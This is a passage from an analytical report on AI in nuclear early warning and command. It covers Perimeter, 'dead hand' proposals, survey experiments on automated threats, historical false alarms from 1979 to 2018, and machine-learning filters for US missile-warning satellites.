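| 50% | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

If better tracking raised the chance from 50% to 90%, the attacker would still have an 88% chance of facing retaliation, but the defender would expect to keep two launchers instead of ten. The defender might put its missiles on higher alert or plan to launch them on warning, even though no sensible rival would attack. It might do the same if it only believed that tracking had improved that much. The 88% figure also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but a single intelligence breakthrough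 could expose all the launchers at once.

AI could also add to hidden nuclear forces. Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines might stay at sea for years, which would give a country with few weapons a more dependable second strike. But they would have nobody on board to stop a mistake. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, although Horowitz reports doubts about how close it is to deployment. The US Air Force chose to keep a crew on its new bomber, the B-21.

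### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

Some strategists have proposed a further step, in which a machine takes over part or all of the decision to retaliate. The best-known precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked as follows once someone had switched it on:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
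2. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

In most accounts, rockets would then broadcast the launch order. Horowitz writes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Johnson cites a 2011 interview in which the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was operational, but its current capabilities are unknown.

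If these accounts are right, Perimeter fits the optimists' theory quite well. It required an actual explosion, so a false missile warning from a satellite, such as one caused by sunlight, could not have triggered it, and a person still made the final decision. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation did not depend on their survival. But a nuclear accident or a single terrorist bomb, combined with a communications failure, might have left the decision to an isolated officer who knew very little about what had happened.

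*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, were leaving US presidents too little time to respond. It quoted an estimate of six minutes from launch to impact for a hypersonic cruise missile. Under its plan, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it. The paper acknowledged that AI's failures were "numerous" and that no system could learn nuclear war by practice, as a program learns the board game Go. Lowther and McGiffin renewed the call in War on the Rocks in 2024.

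This system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, which exposes it to the false alarms that Perimeter avoided. With the illustrative detector in the previous section, leaders who acted on 1% of false alarms would launch by mistake about once in 2,700 years, while software that launched on every alarm would do so about once in 27 years. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, the software would launch by mistake about once in 270 years, still ten times as often as leaders using the original detector.

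O'Brien's reply disputes the premise that new weapons leave leaders less time to respond. Hypersonic glide vehicles are slower over long routes than ballistic missiles, so they give leaders more warning, though less idea of where the weapon will land. The Poseidon torpedo could threaten coastal cities but could hardly reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles do threaten Washington, but they have done so for decades. O'Brien also expects an adversary to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to destroy many of them once it starts. A retaliation system would then have to decide with missing and misleading information, unlike a Go program, which always has the complete and correct board position.

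Leaders may not accept such a system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that politicians have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. Perimeter is only a partial counterexample, because it kept a human in the final step. Horowitz and Johnson think autocrats may be more tempted than elected leaders, because a ruler who distrusts the officer corps could use automation to reduce the number of people able to disobey.

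### Experiments on automated threats

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation has this effect.

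All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In one form of this threat, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, Russian AI would automatically launch at least one nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

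The first experiment, in 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each form of the threat. The second, in 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording, which dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third had 117 members of Parliament, who each read both forms in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

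| Measure | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | about 12 points higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | lower | no clear difference | lower, with support down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | about 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference |

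In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the human-controlled one. Among the MPs, the effect was small, at 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, and they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters.

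Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon was 35% after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat of either kind.

These experiments measure how people react to a threat. They do not show whether automated launch would cause more or fewer accidents, and they did not test AI that only warns or advises. They do suggest a motive for automation unrelated to safety, since the threat works because nobody can easily call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, contrast this kind of threat with Perimeter, which they call fundamentally defensive.

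Participants in the scenario also knew that the system was on, whereas Johnson points out that a state would struggle to prove this to an adversary before a crisis. A state that could not prove it would give up flexibility without gaining deterrence.

### Gaining time without AI

Governments can give leaders more time by changing the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) notes that nobody has tested the assumed benefits of AI for decision time and stability against alternatives. A rough comparison is still possible.

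| Measure | Time gained | Main cost or risk | Useful role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster warning and briefing software | seconds to a few minutes | errors and misplaced trust | does the work itself |
| Giving up launch on warning | hours or more | silo missiles may be lost in a real attack | keeping communications working after an attack |
| Lowering alert levels | hours to days, depending on the method | a rush back to high alert in a crisis | checking satellite images for signs of cheating |
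| Mobile missiles and command posts | removes part of the deadline | expense, and exposure to better tracking | protecting command links |

The policy changes gain far more time than the software, but they have drawbacks. Lowther and McGiffin considered a posture of absorbing the first strike and objected that it would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the country's leaders and damage to its arsenal. They also thought it would require a costly change of plan, with new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. Their objection about deaths is weaker than it looks, because launching on warning does not stop the incoming warheads. It might destroy weapons that the enemy had held back, but it mainly saves the silo missiles.

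Some measures are much cheaper. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, back-up communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, which could give a president who reached it hours more flying time. He also suggests sending submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort", written orders for the crew to follow if the country's leaders are dead. Like Perimeter, such a letter makes retaliation possible without the leadership, but it needs no software, and neither does the delayed-response order that Winnefeld proposed.

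AI complements these measures when it makes waiting safer. A president who has given up launch on warning needs to know that orders will reach the surviving forces, and AI would help by rerouting messages around damaged links. AI could also help two rivals that lowered their alert levels to detect cheating early. Giving up launch on warning makes AI's own mistakes less dangerous. Saltini's test for acceptable use is that a failure of AI must never have catastrophic consequences. Warning software can hardly pass that test while a false warning might lead to a launch within minutes. If leaders always wait for an explosion, the same error would frighten them for half an hour but would not lead to a launch.

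AI replaces these measures if a government treats better detection as a reason to keep launch on warning. Leaders would then face fewer false alarms but have no more time to decide. AI can also directly undermine the alternatives to launch on warning by helping a rival track mobile missiles, which protect a country only as long as the rival cannot follow them.

### When each argument holds

The optimists' argument holds for a state whose forces and communications would survive an attack and whose war plans allow its leaders to wait. The United States comes close to meeting the first condition because it has submarines at sea, but it still keeps the option of launching on warning. The argument also depends on AI being used only for defence. If a programme that improves warning also makes a rival's missiles easier to find, the rival may shorten its own decision time, shifting the risk of a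 mistaken launch to that country.

The pessimists' argument is strongest for a state that doubts its forces would survive an attack. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green predicted that such states would be the most willing to accept risky automation. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as candidates, and suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons reflects its conventional weakness. If so, the countries that most need extra time are the least likely to use it for caution. The prediction is untested, and secrecy around these programmes will make it hard to check.

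Horowitz expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. Early on, crews might accept a false alarm because the software classified it as real. Once they have lost trust in the software, they might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Training and experience can help crews avoid both mistakes by matching their trust to the software's performance before a crisis.

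## What caused past false alarms of nuclear attack

Five false alarms of nuclear attack are documented well enough to reconstruct what people saw on their screens, what had gone wrong and how they found out. Four happened inside American, Soviet or Russian warning systems between 1979 and 1995. The fifth was a public alert in Hawaii in 2018, which went to phones and broadcasters rather than to nuclear forces. Only the Soviet alarm of 1983 began when a sensor misidentified a natural event as a missile, the error that a better classifier would most directly address.

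### 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, a test of new warning software at NORAD caused screens there and at other command posts to show a large Soviet missile attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test simulated World War III and was planned for an off-line backup system. The simulated launches entered the live system, which automatically sent the warning to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain.

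Early press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion because nobody has explained how the test data reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged the exact failure could not be reproduced.

The false attack was convincing because its designers had meant it to look real. Crews had seen false warnings before, but the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command posts, bombers and land-based missiles.

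*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the mismatch because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Brown stressed that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

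A later, less reassuring summary from the National Security Archive says that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that, eight minutes after the warning, NORAD concluded an attack was under way. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown was responsible for the system he was defending, so his memo is not a neutral source.

Brown also told Carter that the accident could not recur, because nobody would again connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, a new radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken order and put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once. In the second case,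 they had told every user about the test 72 hours ahead and had switched on warning lights showing that it was running.

NORAD eventually moved its software testing to a separate site for $16 million. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), Congress's auditors concluded that the 1979 failure was preventable and that the new site should stop it from happening again.

### 1980: twos in place of zeros

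NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's conclusions for transmission, so the messages were wrong even though the computers had analysed the sensor data correctly. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no way to see what it was sending.

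*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of the night of 3 June from several official accounts that do not fully agree. Pavel Podvig is an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
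| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference; soon afterwards a screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
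| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and each post was seeing a different attack. Procedure took up most of the 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds their view far too generous and sees no good reason why someone could not have ended the alarm much earlier.

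Three days later, NORAD restored the same computer configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although the system was known to be producing errors. NORAD formally reported that there was no attack after three and a half minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to stand down.

The suspected chip may not fully explain the false alarms. On 28 May, a screen briefly showed 9,000 missiles, which the crews dismissed, and on 6 June the Pentagon's screen showed six. Podvig points out that a chip inserting twos would not produce either number. Brown reported to Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

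NORAD made simple repairs. It added a program that checked each outgoing message against the original, a display of what it was transmitting, and a line-check message that no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first under most conditions. These changes addressed the known fault, but GAO reported in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

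### 1983: sunlight on a satellite

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Relations with the United States were very poor. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and Moscow feared a surprise attack.

Petrov's console reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Chatham House, a London research institute, has reconstructed his reasoning, largely from interviews he gave later. The computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating. Readings from other satellites appeared to match, and bad weather prevented a visual check. Petrov nevertheless told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had several reasons:

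- An American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and they would not all come from one base.
- Neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed the launches.
- The satellites had been rushed into service, and twelve had already failed. Petrov, an engineer, had spent weeks debugging the main computer.
- The reliability rating was itself suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give its highest rating in those conditions.

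Petrov also had a gut feeling that the United States would not attack in this way. But he later put the odds at 50/50, so his decision was as much a guess as a deduction. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first because, as Physics Today notes, radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. When radar still detected nothing after that, it was clear that he was right. Chatham House estimates that the Soviet side had between eight and 15 minutes for its checks. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

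How much depended on Petrov is uncertain. The satellite warning may have gone straight to the General Staff, in which case he was advising superiors who could already see the alarm. Podvig has also said that the normal Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on home soil before launching. If so, a wrong answer from Petrov would have raised the alert but not been enough to start a war.

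### 1995: a notice that went astray

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off northern Norway with instruments for studying the northern lights. To officers at the Olenegorsk radar station, its altitude and range looked like those of a Trident, an American submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The path suggested a warhead meant to explode high in the atmosphere, Wright explains in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (2015). Such an explosion could blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

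The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but nobody told the radar crews. The notice reportedly gave the launch site but not the time, which depended on the weather.

The crews concluded that the rocket was not a threat after tracking it towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island well away from Russia. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares the conflicting accounts. In most of them the alarm lasted minutes, but a Russian newspaper put it at about half an hour.

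Sources disagree much more about the danger. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's flight with his military chiefs. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rates the incident three out of ten for seriousness. Russian officials had motives to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military image and the forces that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces.

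The dispute also weakens the Barrett model of accidental war. This case was the model's only evidence on how leaders respond to a false alarm in calm times, so if Podvig is right, the model had no evidence on that question.

### 2018: a drill mistaken for an attack

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, although no sensor had detected one. The warning told people to take shelter and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

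In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, the US communications regulator, that the false alert happened during a drill. Hawaii's emergency agency was running the drill during a shift change. The recording that started it included the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" but also, by mistake, the sentence saying it was not a drill. The officer responsible for sending alerts said he believed the attack was real. The day supervisor had assumed the night shift would run the drill, so was not in the room.

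No one else on duty made the same mistake, so a rule requiring a second person's approval would have prevented the alert. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the military quickly confirmed there was no missile. The agency took 13 minutes to say so on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, because its checklist had no step for withdrawing a false alert.

The automated part of the system worked as designed. Phone companies and most broadcasters passed the message on within seconds, and the system did not allow them to question it.

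### What software could have caught

Checking where the data came from would have helped in more of these cases than a better missile classifier. In 1979, the live display could have rejected any message marked as a test. In 1980, comparing the outgoing message with the original would have exposed the erroneous twos. In Hawaii, the software could have required a second officer's approval. These are fixed rules that engineers can inspect and test. Adding a learning program would improve them little and introduce new ways to fail.

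AI would have been more useful in 1995. A language model could have found the Norwegian notice among routine diplomatic messages, extracted the location and alerted the radar crews. But the notice gave no launch time, so the crews would have had to treat any rocket from that site as probably harmless for days. A rival who knew this could disguise an attack as an announced launch, so the notice should make crews less suspicious but not cancel the alarm.

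In 1979 and 1980, people took between one and several minutes to identify the attacks as false by comparing NORAD's display with the direct sensor feeds. Software that combines sensor data could do this in about a second. That might have kept the fighters on the ground in 1979. It might also have prevented the clearest escalation of 3 June 1980, when SAC's crews started their engines two minutes into the alarm. After that, a faster comparison would have made little difference, because the crews soon knew the alarm was false and were working through their procedures.

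The software would also have to be in the right place. On 3 June, NORAD's own analysis was correct, so an excellent AI model doing that analysis would have reached the same conclusion, and the chip would have corrupted its message too. To catch the error, the software would have had to check the warning after it passed through the chip, where it was received.

In 1983, a program that combined data from several satellites might have become more confident in the false warning if the other satellites' readings matched the first, as Chatham House reports. Adding radar data would have corrected the error, but only after enough time had passed for real missiles to appear on radar.

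*Unfamiliar events.* Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train a machine-learning model on simulations. The 1979 false alarm came from NORAD test data that simulated an attack, so a model that judged the attack by its pattern might well have called it genuine. The crews avoided this mistake because they also checked the sensors.

The reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm would probably also have been outside a model's training data, since the satellites had entered service only the year before. Decades of recorded reflections would make a modern classifier much better at recognising that effect, but would help less with a new satellite or an unfamiliar alignment of sun and clouds. The rocket that caused the 1995 alarm would have been even harder to classify correctly because its track resembled a Trident missile's. Without a better example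 to compare it with, a classifier might have identified it as a Trident, as the crew did.

Horowitz and colleagues note that older automated systems, which follow fixed rules, also often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee. The politics of a crisis would be harder for a model to learn than infrared signals. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that a model trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

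An anomaly detector, which flags data that departs from the usual pattern, would easily have caught the false alarm of June 1980. Missile counts jumped from 2 to 200 in eighteen seconds and differed from post to post. But Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy might cause such confusion deliberately. If software responded by telling crews to ignore the warning system, they would miss the real attack that followed.

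Petrov's best-known argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, would be easy to program. Chatham House accepts that software could take the number of missiles into account, but sees difficulty in foreseeing all the other circumstances that might matter. A simple rule that dismissed small launches would have been right about the Norwegian rocket in 1995, but it would be dangerous. Russian planners took a single missile seriously because one high-altitude explosion might open a larger attack, and an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it. Petrov's argument was more persuasive because he also had specific reasons to distrust the satellites.

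Automating his suspicion of the reliability rating would be safer. A program can check whether conditions justify a sensor's reported confidence and warn the crew when they do not.

People can also use context to reach the wrong conclusion. Three and a half weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet controllers mistook a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed off course for an American spy plane they had been tracking. The fighter pilot who followed the airliner reported flashing lights, but this raised no doubts on the ground, and he was ordered to fire. He shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people on board. Having humans in the loop did not prevent the misidentification or the shooting. This was an air-defence error rather than a missile warning, but it happened in the same hostile atmosphere as Petrov's alarm.

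Podvig draws a similar lesson from the June 1980 false alarm. The crews could see direct sensor data that showed no attack, yet they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks readers to imagine that the screen had instead shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if its staff did not understand how the program had reached its conclusion. The fault was noticeable because the numbers made no sense, and a fluent summary of the same data might have hidden it.

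The table gives a judgement on each case, assuming that AI had been added to the system in use at the time, with the same sensors and procedures.

| Alarm | Cause | What resolved it | Would AI plausibly have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, NORAD | Test data entered the live system | Officers compared the display with the sensors | Helped a little by comparing faster; hurt if it judged the attack by its pattern |
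| 1980, NORAD | A faulty chip altered outgoing messages | Officers compared sensors and saw inconsistent numbers | Helped a little in the first two minutes; fixed rules would do as well |
| 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reached the satellites' sensors | Petrov doubted the satellites and the size of the attack; radar stayed silent | Uncertain; hurt if it pooled matching satellite errors |
| 1995, Russia | The launch notice did not reach radar crews | Crews followed the rocket's path | Helped by delivering the notice; a classifier alone probably made no difference |
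| 2018, Hawaii | An officer believed a drill was real | The military confirmed there was no missile | No difference; a second approval would have prevented it |

### Gaps in the record

Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate for people or software. They are also a biased sample, because they include many examples of human judgement working but none in which its failure led to a launch. None of the four military alarms happened during a direct nuclear confrontation like the one over Cuba in 1962. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American false alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis.

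Governments have released the evidence selectively. The Archive learned of the May 1980 episode from a declassified memo more than thirty years later, and was still pressing for other records in 2012. Blair reported that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. The Soviet case was secret until a retired general mentioned it in his memoirs in the 1990s. The sample includes no cases from China, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

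The available accounts of false alarms conflict, sometimes on basic facts. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that a call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with a report of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dated this story to November 1979, but Podvig links it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour and the growing number of missiles.

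Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO reported in 1981 that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements could all be true, because bombers with their engines running can alarm an adversary even if they are not about to attack.

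The largest gap in the record is the false alarms that software prevented. When software correctly rejects a reflection or a corrupted message, there may be no conference or investigation for historians to study. The fixes of 1980 may have stopped many false warnings or hardly any, and no public count exists. Histories of false alarms therefore mostly cover cases where automation failed and people caught the error.

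## AI in missile warning, crisis forecasting and communications

Public evidence about current missile-warning software comes mainly from press releases and contract notices. One developer says that its missile-warning software, which contains machine learning, has been in use by the US Space Force since September 2025. A separate filter for false tracks was due in early 2025, but no public announcement seems to confirm that it entered service. In September 2026, the Pentagon invited bids for a broader tool that would combine sensor data with intelligence reports. AI that routes launch orders is still only a proposal, as far as the public record shows.

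### Telling a missile from a fire

Infrared satellites detect much more than missiles. The Defense Support Program, a series of satellites first launched in 1970 and retired in September 2026, also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) has the same problem. Its software joins successive detections that seem to come from one moving object into "tracks", most of which are not missiles. Space Force crews follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*), which implies about five real events a month.

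A machine-learning filter would typically sort the tracks in four steps:

1. The satellite records bright spots in successive images, and existing software joins them into a track.
2. The filter measures features of the track, such as its speed, shape, altitude and changes in brightness.
3. A model trained on labelled past tracks turns these features into a score.
4. The filter removes tracks that score below a threshold or marks them as doubtful.

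The combination of features matters more than any one of them. A missile accelerates upwards for several minutes, and its bright plume disappears when the engines stop. A forest fire can be very bright, but it stays in place and burns for hours. An aircraft moves but does not climb out of the atmosphere, and sensor noise can produce a track that jumps in ways no missile could. A rocket carrying a satellite behaves much like a missile, so crews also need to know where it was launched and where it is heading.

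The defence company Northrop Grumman built such a filter for SBIRS, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A Space Force team proposed the idea and won $3 million of the $5.4 million budget in an internal competition. The filter assesses dozens of features in real time. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* gives the reduction as 70% and calls the filter a "concept". This table applies both figures to the monthly workload.

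| | No filter | 70% reduction | 80% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tracks a month | about 6,500 | about 1,950 | about 1,300 |
| Average time between tracks | 7 minutes | 22 minutes | 34 minutes |
| False tracks for each real one | 1,200 | 360 | 240 |

A filter that removed 80% of the tracks would give crews much more time to examine each remaining one. But it would not remove 80% of the false alarms that reach commanders, because crews already reject nearly all false tracks before these become warnings. The remaining false alarms may come from the tracks that look most like missiles, which a filter is least likely to remove.

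Accounts differ on what the crews would see. Sodders writes that the filter would reduce the number of false events shown to operators. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET that the system would still show operators a track that did not look like a real missile, but would mark it as doubtful. If the filter hid a real missile by mistake, the crew would have to rely on another sensor to find it. Marking doubtful tracks instead of hiding them would let the crew catch such a mistake, but they would also have to look at more false tracks.

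Stengel also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If new satellites produced five times as many, a filter that removed 80% of them would only return crews to their original workload. A new foreign missile could also be misclassified until engineers add it to the training data.

It is unclear whether the filter is in use. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim also reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start in 2025. The Space Force may have introduced the filter without announcing it, or a newer ground system may have superseded it.

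### Machine learning in the new ground system

That newer system, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), processes data from the warning satellites. SciTec (2025), which wrote its processing software, announced that the Space Force had accepted the software for use by the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado on 23 September 2025. A SciTec director said it had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and was making the system more sensitive, so that crews could detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

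The official accounts of this delivery do not mention AI. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, credits it with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. Space Operations Command, whose crews use it, describes greater accuracy, a faster pace and stronger cyber defences. None of the three accounts gives an error rate or separates the contribution of machine learning from that of newer conventional software. SciTec has a commercial reason to advertise its AI. It says the system finds more missiles, which is not evidence of fewer false alarms. If Stengel is right about sensitive sensors, there might be more of them.

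Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes FORGE's first use as supporting regional military operations and technical intelligence. In spring 2025, the Space Force planned for FORGE to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron's round-the-clock national warning mission by early 2027. If that schedule has held, FORGE is in use but has not yet taken on the mission most relevant to nuclear decisions.

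The Space Force also plans to feed data from ground-based early-warning radars into FORGE. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a senior manager of the programme, described matching a detection from SBIRS with information from a radar. This would automate the comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It would also pass both sources of data required by the two-sensor rule through one software system, where a single fault could affect both. Crews could keep an independent check if they still received direct feeds from the satellites and radars.

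The data will also change as the Space Force adds satellite constellations in low and medium orbits to follow hypersonic weapons after their engines burn out. Northrop built its filter from archived SBIRS tracks, many of them from satellites about 36,000 kilometres up. A missile looks different from a low satellite moving quickly over the ground, so engineers would need new examples before they could trust the same kind of filter on that data.

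### The Synthesis Engine request

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies in September 2026 for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with bids due on 24 September. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geographical data and classified intelligence reports. The unit says existing tools struggle to separate objects that are close together, follow new threats and keep their models of those threats current.

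| Requirement | What the unit asked for |
|---|---|
| Speed | Results within five seconds of data arriving, preferably two |
| Volume | 20–30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes |
| Output | Alerts with confidence scores, displays for people and direct links to other machines |
| Human role | An analyst reviews the alerts, a person supervises the process, or the process is automated |
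| Evidence | Significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems |

The normal data rate is roughly that of a single high-definition video stream, so the engine would probably work mainly on data that other software had already filtered. It could not detect a missile if that software had discarded the missile's data.

Peck describes the project as a tool for missile defence and does not link it to NC3, but the two missions share sensors, and an alert could reach people in both. Those people should not act on the same score. Firing an interceptor at a missile that does not exist wastes a scarce and expensive weapon, while wrongly telling a president that a nuclear attack is under way could lead to a far worse mistake, so automated responses are much easier to justify for interceptors than for nuclear warning.

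A confidence score also needs a clear meaning. If the engine gives many alerts a score of 90%, about 90% of them should turn out to be real. Engineers could check this against the many missiles that countries fire in tests and regional wars, but not against a nuclear attack.

Adding intelligence reports to the score also creates a risk that leaders will count the same evidence twice. Suppose that on a tense day an alarm from the sensors alone is 9% likely to be real, as in the earlier worked example. Intelligence that multiplies the odds of an attack by 100 would raise that to 91%. If the engine had already made this adjustment and a commander made it again, the commander would believe the alarm was 99.9% likely to be real. The estimated chance of a false alarm would fall from about one in 11 to one in 1,000 without any new evidence. Showing the sensor evidence and the political assessment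 as separate scores would make this mistake less likely.

### Routing orders and defending networks

Some officers see a larger role for AI in routing messages than in detecting missiles. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, describes using AI to find the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to the forces. Signals might travel in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and Neuman does not think a human operator could identify the safest one.

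Such software would track delays, losses and signs of tampering on each link, and estimate which route was most likely to deliver a message in time. This would help less with a launch order, which is short enough for operators to send over several routes at once. If three independent routes each had a 70% chance of working, at least one would deliver the order 97% of the time. That is more reliable than using a single route with a 90% chance, even if the software could always find one. Choosing a route matters more for a video conference or a large file, which would take up too much capacity if sent several times. It also matters when several routes depend on the same damaged relay, because extra copies then add little.

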